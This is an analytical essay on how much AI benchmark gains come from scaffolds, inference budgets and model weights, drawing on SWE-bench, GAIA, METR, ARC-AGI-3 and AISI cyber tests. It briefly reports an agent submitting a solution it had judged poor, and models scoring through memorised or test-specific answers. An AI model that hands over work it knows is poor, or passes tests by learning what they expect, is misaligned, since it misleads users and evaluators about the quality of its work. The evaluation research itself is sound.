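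Liu and colleagues also say scaffolds and models contribute about equally, which conflicts with Bulut's 14% and 81%. They compared the gaps between best and worst, which were 38 points for scaffolds and 48 for models, but one extreme case can stretch a gap like this. Their comparisons include RAG, a 2023 scaffold that gave the model a selection of files instead of letting it explore the project, and Ge and colleagues rank RAG far below every other scaffold. Liu and colleagues' equation also had 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 average scores, so its close fit (an R² of 0.989) is weak evidence that the effects of model and scaffold add together.

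Interactions between models and scaffolds may become more important, and Ge and colleagues warn that their additive equation may stop working as developers train more models alongside specialised scaffolds. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* gives a possible example, in which GPT-5.4 models did better in OpenAI's Codex program than in a plain command-line scaffold. But a developer's scaffold is not always best for its own models. Ge and colleagues rank Claude Code near the bottom because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other scaffolds on Terminal-Bench. On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's CORE-Bench, however, Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the alternatives.

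### Variance between runs and progress over time

Bulut's equation measures how much runs differ from one another and doesn't include dates, so the 81% is not the share of AI progress that came from better weights. Models can differ for reasons unrelated to progress. For example, a developer may release a small, cheap model and a large one on the same day.

The shares of score variance due to models and scaffolds can differ substantially from their shares of progress, as an invented example shows. Suppose developers release three models a year for three years. The first year's models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2 logits, and each later year's models are 1 logit better. Scaffolds also improve by 1 logit a year, and everyone uses the same scaffold in a given year. If testers run all nine models in all three scaffolds, models account for 83% of the variance and scaffolds for 17%. But between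 the first year and the third, better models and better scaffolds each added 2 logits to the best available system, so each accounts for half of the progress.

Improvements in scaffolds are especially hard to see in the SWE-bench data for two reasons. Bulut's labels merge all versions of a scaffold, so a scaffold that improved every few months has a single value of γ. And 39 of the 166 runs used mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple scaffold that the benchmark's maintainers use to compare models on equal terms. Teams also choose their models and scaffolds together. If the strongest teams adopt the newest models first, some of the benefit of their engineering will appear to come from the models.

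### The best agent and the best model in a simple scaffold

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks two records on SWE-bench over time. The first is the best score of any model in a simple scaffold, a loop in which the model reasons, acts and sees the result. The second is the best score of any agent, using the best scaffold that outside developers had built by then. The simple scaffold stays roughly the same, so a rise in the first record comes mainly from better weights. The gap between the two records shows how much better scaffolds added at each date.

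The gap was largest in late 2024, when scaffolding provided an "almost 40% increase in average ...". The Institute doesn't say whether this means 40 percentage points or a relative increase of 40%, but other scores from the time make a relative increase more likely. The best published agents then solved between 55% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. A gap of 40 points would put the best model in a simple scaffold at 15% to 22%, and several teams had already done better than that. A relative increase of about 40% would take a model from 45% to roughly 62%.

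Until then, new models in the simple scaffold had not matched the best agents of the previous generation, so someone with an older model and a good scaffold could do more than someone with the newest model and a basic scaffold.

### One name, two sets of weights

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simple scaffold and got about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public scaffold known to use the model reached 62.2%. If both results came from the same weights, the better scaffold almost doubled the score.

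But Anthropic released two checkpoints under that name, in June and October 2024. Pimpale and colleagues' appendix shows that the 33% came from the October checkpoint, but they don't state which one produced the 62.2%. In a post about the October checkpoint, Anthropic wrote that no model had yet passed 50%, so the 62.2% must have come later. By then developers had reason to use the newer, better checkpoint, but they could still have used the older one.

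Two other results are explicitly for the October checkpoint. Anthropic reported 49% in its own simple scaffold. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* (Ganhotra, 2025) lists 53.0% in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold.

| Scaffold | June 2024 weights | October 2024 weights |
|---|---|---|
| Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold | 26.9% | 33.1% |
| Anthropic's simple scaffold | – | 49% |
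| OpenHands with CodeAct 2.1 | – | 53.0% |
| Best public scaffold, 62.2% | Not stated | Not stated |

The confirmed difference between scaffolds for one set of weights is therefore 20 points, about three times the 6 points that the new checkpoint added in Pimpale and colleagues' scaffold. The 29-point difference is probably also real, but it is not confirmed for fixed weights. Liu and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores varied by 29.8 points across nine scaffolds, but this figure has the same uncertainty because their label for the model has no date and may cover both checkpoints.

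Most of the 20 points is the difference between two scaffolds that their developers both called simple. Each gave the model a command line and a tool for editing files. Pimpale and colleagues stopped every attempt after 50 messages. Anthropic let the model continue until it stopped on its own or filled its 200,000-token context, and some tasks took more than 100 turns. The inference budget may explain much of the difference in scores. A comparison between the best agent and a simple scaffold therefore depends on how large an inference budget the simple one allows.

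The size of the gain also depends on the starting score. From Anthropic's 49% at release, the October weights had gained only 4 points in OpenHands by the end of December. If the 62.2% run used them too, they had gained 13 points in little more than two months. The gain from 33% would look much larger, but partly because the test behind that score was restrictive.

### Why the gap narrowed

The Institute's later tests, which cover models released up to October 2025, show the two records converging. Scores from the following months suggest that this continued. In February 2026, the best model in one fixed, minimal scaffold solved 76.8% of SWE-bench Verified, according to a list published by the programmer Simon Willison. The highest score developers had reported with any scaffold was 80.9%, which is 5% higher in relative terms.

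Pimpale and colleagues expected the gap to remain wide. In February 2025 they forecast that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the tasks with little elicitation and 87% with the best available. The 87% forecast was only slightly too high, but the 54% forecast was more than 20 points too low. Models in simple scaffolds had caught up much faster than the earlier trend implied, although part of the difference may be that the minimal scaffold of 2026 was less restrictive than theirs.

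One explanation is that developers trained models to do what scaffolds had done for them, such as planning a repair and checking that it works. If so, these abilities moved from scaffold to weights, as step-by-step reasoning did. The Institute also suggests two other explanations. The benchmark may be saturated, with too few unsolved tasks left for a better scaffold to make much difference. Or scaffold developers may need time to adapt to each new model, so the best agents temporarily lag behind.

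Saturation is easier to assess in logits than in percentage points. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores for several models both in mini-SWE-agent and in their developers' own scaffolds.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Developer's scaffold | Gap, points | Gap, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.7% | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.7% | 7.8 | 0.36 |
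| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 76.2% | 2.0 | 0.11 |

The gap also shrinks in logits, so the compression of percentages near the top cannot fully explain the decline. But the last row depends on which run represents Gemini 3 Pro. Bulut found another run of that model in mini-SWE-agent, with a reported score of 69.6%, but excluded it because its task-by-task file wrongly marked every task as unsolved. With that score, the gap would be 6.6 points, or 0.34 logits, almost the same as for Claude Sonnet 4. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

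Flaws in the benchmark are another possible explanation. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would stop using the benchmark, which it had helped create. OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that the tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, or about 16% of the whole benchmark. It also found that the tasks and their solutions had been leaking into training data.

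Both flaws would narrow the gap. A better scaffold can't help a model legitimately pass a test that rejects correct work, and a model that has memorised a solution doesn't need a good scaffold to find it. A model that scored 97% in a simple scaffold could gain at most 3 points from a better one. Such a score would also be hard to explain if about 16% of the tests reject correct solutions, unless the model had learned what those tests expect. The convergence on SWE-bench is therefore poor evidence that scaffolds have stopped mattering on harder or less familiar tasks.

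### Epoch AI's repeat of its own tests

Retesting old weights in a better setup avoids some of these problems, since fixed weights cannot memorise anything new. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI retested key models on February 12, 2026, after a major upgrade to its scaffold, its token limits and the computer environments in which the tasks run. The models' performance improved "significantly".

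This is a post-release gain, but Epoch AI's page gives no before-and-after scores for individual models, so its size is unknown. Epoch AI also changed the scaffold, the token budget and the test environments at the same time. A better scaffold or a larger token budget can let a model do more, while repairing a faulty test environment only gives it credit for work it could already do. To measure how much each change contributed, Epoch AI would have had to run the same models with each change separately.

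The upgrade also changed Epoch AI's default chart, which now shows only results from the new setup. An older model therefore appears with its original release date but a score from a 2026 scaffold.

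## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Unlike Epoch AI's upgrade or the SWE-bench leaderboard, a planned experiment can hold the weights and tasks fixed and change only the scaffold. Several such experiments appeared in 2026, with effects ranging from no detectable difference to about 80 points.

### Three scaffolds on GAIA

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) registered predictions and an analysis plan before running five models in three scaffolds. GAIA has 466 questions that test a general assistant's web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest of its three levels and 86 from the middle one, with three attempts at each question.

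The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second gives the same model three roles: a planner proposes steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater checks the answer and can send it back. In the third, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then gets a fresh prompt to carry it out. The table gives the share of correct answers at Level 2, leaving out runs that a software bug cut short.

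| Model | ReAct | Planner, actor and rater | Plan, then execute | Largest gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 |

Starace predicted that flagship models would depend less on the scaffold than weaker ones, but rejected the prediction after seeing the results. If it were generally true, post-release gains would shrink with each generation of models. Among the Claude models, the Level 1 results fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. At Level 2, however, Opus had the largest gap of all.

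Much of Opus's 28-point gap depends on how Starace treated missing runs. Of 6,255 planned runs, 348 did not finish, and 314 of those hit a bug in how Anthropic's software reported failed web requests. The bug affected only Claude models in the two planning scaffolds, and it ended 43 of Opus's 258 three-role runs at Level 2. If those 43 runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. If Opus had succeeded in 56% of them, its average in ReAct, the gap would be about 23 points. The lost runs were probably longer than average and perhaps harder, because the bug tended to occur after the software had removed old web addresses from a long record.

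ReAct also had different tools, with a web browser where the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Starace acknowledges that any comparison with ReAct therefore measures the loop and the tools together. The two planning scaffolds had identical tools. Opus's scores on them differ by only 1 point and Sonnet's by 3, while Haiku's differ by 26. In this fairer comparison, Haiku, the weakest Claude model, depended most on the scaffold, as Starace had predicted. Gemini does not fit this pattern, as it scored 11 points higher when it planned first and then executed, whereas Haiku did far better with three roles.

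Starace had also planned to turn on extended reasoning, but ran every model without it because its cost varied unpredictably between providers. A scaffold that makes a model plan may help more when the model can't reason at length before acting, so the gaps could be smaller with reasoning on.

The planning scaffolds used fewer tool calls. At Level 2, the models averaged 22 per attempt in ReAct, about 9 with three roles and about 6 when they planned first, although the different tools may explain part of this. The cost of a correct answer ranged from $0.23 to $1.20, and the cheapest combination, Gemini with a plan made in advance, was also the most accurate.

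### The same accuracy at a hundredth of the cost

Gundlach and colleagues found the largest differences in cost. They analysed 18 models on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which typically runs each model in both a scaffold written for the benchmark and a general one. In the strongest cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, which would make the switch worth two years of progress. If prices fall by only 40% a year, as Zhu estimated, the switch would be worth about nine years.

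Gundlach and colleagues then asked whether scaffolds or models explain more of the differences in accuracy, measured in logits. They started with an equation that used the benchmark and the logarithm of cost to predict accuracy. It explained about 52% of the variation. Adding scaffolds to the equation improved it more than adding models did.

Bulut credited most of the variance on SWE-bench to the model, which seems to contradict this result because Bulut compared accuracy regardless of cost, while Gundlach and colleagues compared it at equal cost. Suppose a model solves 60% of a benchmark's tasks in either of two scaffolds, but a run costs $1,000 in one and $10 in the other. The scaffolds look equal on accuracy alone, but controlling for cost gives the cheaper one a large advantage, because a $1,000 run would be expected to score higher. Controlling for cost also shrinks the advantage attributed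 to strong models, because they tend to cost more and the cost term absorbs part of their lead. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* found the same contrast within one experiment, where the scaffold hardly affected which tasks the models solved but doubled the amount of text one model used.

The form of the equation also biases the result towards scaffolds. Most of the specialised scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the equation can fit a separate scaffold effect on almost every benchmark. Each model, however, gets a single effect across all benchmarks, from programming to web browsing. If a model is good at programming and poor at web browsing, that difference does not count towards the models' share.

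Gundlach and colleagues measured most of the other scaffolds against the general one, which makes the model take every action by writing Python code, even to search the web. They note that a weaker baseline, such as one without tools, would have made the specialised scaffolds look even better. On GAIA, moving from the general scaffold to a specialised one helped some models and hurt others, and any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their order. But on a scientific programming benchmark, a scaffold that had models debug their own code made all of them cheaper and more accurate.

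Gundlach and colleagues warn that they have too little data over time to say whether scaffolds have improved. The hundredfold saving is therefore a difference between two scaffolds, and it counts as a post-release gain only if the cheaper one was unavailable when the model was released.

### Claude Code and Codex on METR's tasks

METR compares agents by their time horizon. It estimates how long a skilled person needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the results:

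chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 4 hours and β is 0.6, the agent has a 50% chance on a four-hour task and about a 77% chance on a one-hour task. A scaffold that added 0.6 logits on every task would double this agent's horizon to 8 hours.

METR usually measures time horizons with two general scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before each action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial products would do better by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex. Codex is a simple loop with a more sophisticated tool for editing files, and Claude Code can also start helper agents to search code or plan. Both products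 use much more elaborate prompts than METR's scaffolds, and each developer has tuned its product for its own models.

Claude Code did not do significantly better than ReAct, and Codex did not do significantly better than Triframe. METR randomly resampled its results many times to see how much they depended on chance. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so the evidence leaned towards Triframe. METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials with other Claude and GPT models.

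Raising the token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed Opus's time horizon in Claude Code. METR tested the higher limit because Opus's results had not clearly levelled off by 8 million tokens, so the commercial scaffolds might have needed more.

Other limitations are harder to dismiss. METR ran Claude Code and Codex without a user, although people usually work alongside them. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus in Claude Code reached the last step of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thought that small changes, such as prompting the agents not to give up early, might improve the results moderately. It also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI tuned for coding in Codex. METR doubted that this version would more than double the time horizon, but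 even a doubling would be a large gain.

The result also depends on which scaffolds METR used for comparison. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the scaffold written for that benchmark, but this advantage may come as much from the other scaffold's weakness as from Claude Code's strengths. METR's preliminary tests suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so METR compared each commercial product with the scaffold that seemed to suit its model better.

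### What differed on ARC-AGI-3

The gaps are much larger on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard scaffold limits what a model can remember. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on November 17, 2026, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this run used the scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. The model scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

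The standard harness carries forward only the model's own notes, while the adapted one keeps the model's hidden reasoning, as in ARC Prize's tests of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The score depends on how many actions the model takes on each level compared with people, so a model that spends actions rediscovering a rule can lose points even if it finishes the game.

How much the adapted harness helped depended on how much GPT-6 Astra reasoned before each move. The harness raised the model's score by 36 points at the highest reasoning setting, from 17.5% to 98.0% at the low setting, and from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning set to none. The model should produce little hidden reasoning when the setting is none, so much of the gain probably came from keeping a fuller record of play. On games that the model solved in both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens in the adapted one.

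The choice of harness also affects how much newer weights appear to add. Between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, the best score rose from 62.7% to 70.3% in the standard harness, but only from 99.9% to 100% in the adapted one. A larger gain was impossible in the adapted harness because scores cannot exceed 100%.

Outside developers have achieved large gains without changing a model's weights or relying on its provider's settings. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games in this harness, compared with 13% in the standard one and 38% with OpenAI's settings. The 95% is somewhat generous, because the team reran games that scored below 80 with more reasoning and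 kept the better result. The games were also public, which gave the team more opportunity to fit the harness to the test. Even so, most of Sol's gain came from how the harness organised its work.

### Medical records and simulated customers

*MedicalHarness* ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the harness for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the harness and the interaction together accounted for a larger share of the variance, 40%.

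To find out why, the experimenters built a small harness in which they could switch off one function at a time. One function summarised the record when it grew too long. Without it, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of context space in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its browser score fell from 44% to about 5%. Removing the summaries made almost no difference on clinical calculations, which took far fewer tokens. Another function kept the current plan in view. Removing it cut GPT-OSS-120B's browser score from 18% to about zero but left Qwen's unchanged.

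Many of the differences between the five full harnesses came from whether the model delivered an answer at all. On calculations and patient histories, the share of runs that ended with an answer varied by up to 54 points between harnesses. On questions that the model answered in every harness, scores usually differed by 2 to 6 points.

Small experiments can exaggerate the effect of changing the scaffold. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in the four scaffolds built into τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents deal with a simulated customer. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by as much as 27 points and changed the models' ranking. But each score came from one attempt at each of 15 tasks, so 27 points is only four tasks, and the differences were not statistically significant.

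Zhang and colleagues' other experiment gives clearer evidence. It used a data-retrieval benchmark in which an agent must collect records page by page, retry failed requests and remove duplicates. When the scaffold did all of this, seven models submitted identical data. When the models had to do it themselves, four scored 100%, one scored 40% and two scored zero.

### When the scaffold matters

These experiments suggest that improving a scaffold helps most when the old one kept the model from using an ability it already had. A model may forget the rules of a game, run out of room for its history or fail to submit an answer. Fixing such problems can add tens of points, especially on long tasks. Once a scaffold provides adequate memory, suitable tools and a reliable way to finish, a more elaborate one often adds little, as METR found with Claude Code and Codex.

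Scaffolds can also matter because they do part of the task themselves. Zhang and colleagues' scaffold removed the duplicates, and Zeng and colleagues' harness imposed a method that Sol had not used successfully alone. In such cases, a weaker model may catch up with a stronger one, or a strong model may do something nobody had seen it do.

The shares of variance in these studies therefore depend heavily on which scaffolds and models the researchers included. Adding one very weak scaffold or model raises the share attributed to that factor.

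### Training a model with its scaffold

Developers increasingly have reason to build models and scaffolds together, although the division between the two has so far assumed that they are separate products. OpenAI says it trains its models to retain their private reasoning and to continue from a summary when a conversation grows too long, as they do in ChatGPT and Codex. ARC Prize's standard harness therefore tested Sol under conditions that differed from its training.

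*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a competition system that ran an open model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, inside Codex. The system recorded the model's exact output and the probability of each token, and Frieder used these records for reinforcement learning. In each of two competitions, one selected submission used weights trained this way. Frieder credits the system's high scores to many choices in design, training and use rather than to any single component.

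Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic trains Claude inside Claude Code and adapts Claude Code to Claude. If so, other companies could not easily copy the result, and their own scaffolds might even work less well with each new Claude model. The available data can't show whether this is happening. METR's test gives no sign of a large advantage for a company's own scaffold, and the medical experiment includes a counterexample, in which GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model, did better in Anthropic's Claude Code than in OpenAI's Codex on all four kinds of task.

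If joint training becomes important, the usual ways of dividing a gain between the weights and the scaffold will no longer work. For example, a developer might improve a scaffold and then train new weights inside it.

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weights trained in the old scaffold | 50% | 48% |
| Weights trained in the new scaffold | 52% | 65% |

The developer's system improves by 15 points, from 50% to 65%. The new scaffold alone lowers the score by 2 points, and the new weights alone raise it by 2, so the interaction between them accounts for all 15. The Shapley rule would give 5.5 points to the scaffold and 9.5 to the weights, but only because it splits the interaction equally by convention.

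The new weights exist only because the new scaffold did. Their 17-point advantage in the new scaffold counts as embodied progress, even though work on the scaffold made it possible. Running more tests would not resolve this, because the table already contains every combination. If the developer had never built the scaffold, it would have trained different weights, and no test can show how those would have performed.

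A tester can still measure the old weights' post-release gain, which is −2 points in this example. Someone who saw only the developer's 15-point improvement and credited it to better scaffolding would wrongly expect the old weights to benefit too.

The model's contribution can be hard to separate from the scaffold's even without retraining. In another ARC-AGI-3 test, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra run its own code, and the model wrote map readers, route planners and small software libraries for individual games. These programs did the job of a scaffold, but the model produced them during the test. Counting them as part of the scaffold would credit the scaffold with work that a weaker model might not have been able to do.

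## The UK AI Security Institute's tests with larger computing budgets

A model can do better after release without changes to its weights or scaffold if its user lets it use more tokens on each task. The inference budget is therefore a third factor in a score, and the easiest to change, since raising it takes money rather than training or programming. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured its effect. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average, and that all cost less than $60.

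AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out that large budgets also become affordable to more people as the price per token falls. But users of an old model may not benefit much, because Zhu found that the price of using the same model falls much more slowly than the price of a given level of ability. Most of the saving therefore goes to people who switch to newer models. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can also move them to cheaper chips.

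### Six models with up to 30 million tokens

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) kept the scaffold fixed and varied the model and the budget. The tests covered three generations of models each from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). The five benchmarks were Terminal-Bench, SWE-Bench Pro, FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many fields) and the harder part of HealthBench (medical conversations marked against doctors' criteria). The maximum budget per attempt was between 5 and 30 million tokens, depending on the benchmark.

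The scaffold was a simple ReAct loop. When the transcript passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the older part. The model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if three or more in a row were effectively the same.

Each model attempted each task ten times. In five runs, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned, and the run stopped at the first fully correct answer.

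McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI data on cyber tasks, all from runs in which the models were told whether they had succeeded. Ten models had attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks with up to 50 million tokens each. In these tasks, the model must break into a small system to retrieve hidden text. Five models had attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens.

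### The cumulative success curve

To show how success depends on the budget, McFadyen and colleagues record when each run first reaches a correct answer. The cumulative success curve is

S(t) = (1 / N) × sum over all N runs of s(i) × [k(i) ≤ t]

Here s(i) is 1 if run i ever produces a correct answer and 0 if it doesn't, and k(i) is the number of tokens the run has used when it first does so. The bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it is true and 0 otherwise. If three of five runs first succeed after 0.4, 3 and 8 million tokens and the other two never do, S is 20% at 1 million tokens, 40% at 5 million and 60% at 10 million.

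One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget, provided the model would have worked the same way under a lower limit. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the final score is a lower bound on what the model could do with more tokens.

The curve can never fall, because a run keeps its credit even if the model later replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores were lower on most benchmarks. The largest drop was on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse.

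### Gains from larger budgets

The table compares each benchmark's usual budget with the enlarged one, averaging over the six models and both kinds of run. The last column gives the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Enlarged budget, tokens | Gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
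| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

Scores on Terminal-Bench rose little mainly because the token budget increased by only 37%. For the same proportional increase in budget, scores rose nearly as much as on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at the largest budget tested. Terminal-Bench's usual token budget is also uncertain because the benchmark limits time instead. McFadyen and colleagues converted its time limits to between 0.9 and 7.3 million tokens and measured the gain from the top of that range.

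The first two gains are imprecise. McFadyen and colleagues don't define the ± figures, but these figures are nearly as large as the gains, which suggests that models differed widely in how much they benefited. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so its average gain is less than one and a half tasks per model.

The scaffold may explain the flat results. Without feedback, 92% of SWE-Bench Pro runs and every HealthBench run ended because the model kept repeating its answer, and raising the token limit cannot help a run that stops before reaching it. A scaffold that pushed the model to try a different approach might use the extra tokens. METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also found almost no benefit from a larger budget on its mostly software tasks, so the flat result on SWE-Bench Pro is not unique to this scaffold.

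Cyber tasks benefited more consistently from larger budgets. All ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, where improving means gaining at least 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens. In the March tests, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of points, so each further gain of that size takes as many additional tokens as the entire budget before it. To find an economical limit, AISI recommends cost per success, a measure from the security company Irregular that divides the cost of all attempts by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because few attempts succeed, and it rises again at large budgets because many attempts continue after a fatal mistake.

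### When feedback is realistic

Feedback on correctness resembles real use when people can check the results themselves, as when an attacker sees whether an exploit has opened a system or a programmer runs tests. But feedback helped most on open-ended expert questions, where the person asking usually can't check the answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 points with feedback and 9 without, while the larger budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. The figures without feedback are closer to what an ordinary user could get, and even they assume that the user can pick out the right answer from several.

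Allowing repeated submissions also raised scores where a larger token limit did not. It added about 14 points on both SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench, with most of the gain coming within three or four answers. A test that accepts only one answer can therefore understate a model's ability, even with a large token budget.

The HealthBench gain is less trustworthy, and part of it is probably spurious. A language model marked the answers, and the differences between its marks and those of two stronger models had a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale that generally runs from 0 to 1. Keeping the best of several noisy marks favours answers that were marked too high by chance. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel because they go equally in both directions, but such errors would still inflate the best mark.

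A tester must also decide whether to spend the budget on one long run or several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run using the whole budget with ten runs using a tenth of it each, and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded. Splitting the budget raised the score from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 63% to 65% on FrontierMath. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting, and on FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

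### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, succeeds more often on tasks already within reach, or needs fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure these separately. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, so a single lucky success doesn't count. Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on those tasks, and efficiency is the number of output tokens needed to solve them.

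The table gives the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest, released 10 to 12 months later, on tasks of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, points | Reliability, points | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | No clear change |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | No clear change |
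| HealthBench | +10 | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

The FrontierMath figures are the least reliable because they come from 12 public problems that newer models may have seen in training. The efficiency figures compare different sets of tasks, since newer models solve harder ones. On the 27 capture-the-flag tasks that every model solved, token use fell by about 60% rather than 75%. AISI also reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

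Efficiency helps a newer model most when the budget is small, because each token goes further. Reach matters more at large budgets, because harder tasks usually take more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled person would take, using 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks. The relationship was roughly

tokens needed = constant × (human time)^k

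with k between about 0.7 and 1.0. AISI illustrates this with thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Those round numbers rise faster than the formula allows, since even with k at 1 an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The direction is clear, however, and it means that a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. The Last Ones would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

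### Newer weights make larger budgets more valuable

Computing budgets and model weights are complements, in the economic sense, if a larger budget adds more to a model with better weights. In that case, part of the gain comes from the interaction between the two, and a test with a small fixed budget understates the newest models' capabilities the most.

McFadyen and colleagues checked this by measuring how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens once it had begun to succeed, then correlating that rate with release date. They used a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that every newer model gained faster than every older one. The correlation was 0.94 for the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 for both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, and between −0.07 and 0.20 for the other three benchmarks. With only six models, a correlation at least as strong as 0.60 in either direction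 would arise by chance about 14% of the time. The evidence that budgets and weights are complements is therefore strong for cyber tasks, suggestive for mathematics and command-line work, and absent for the other three benchmarks.

### How the token limit changes the trend

AISI tracks cyber progress with a time horizon like METR's, but sets it at the task length where a model succeeds 80% of the time instead of 50%. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024, and leaving out any one model kept the estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had since done much better than the trend predicted.

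Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 with a budget of 2 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

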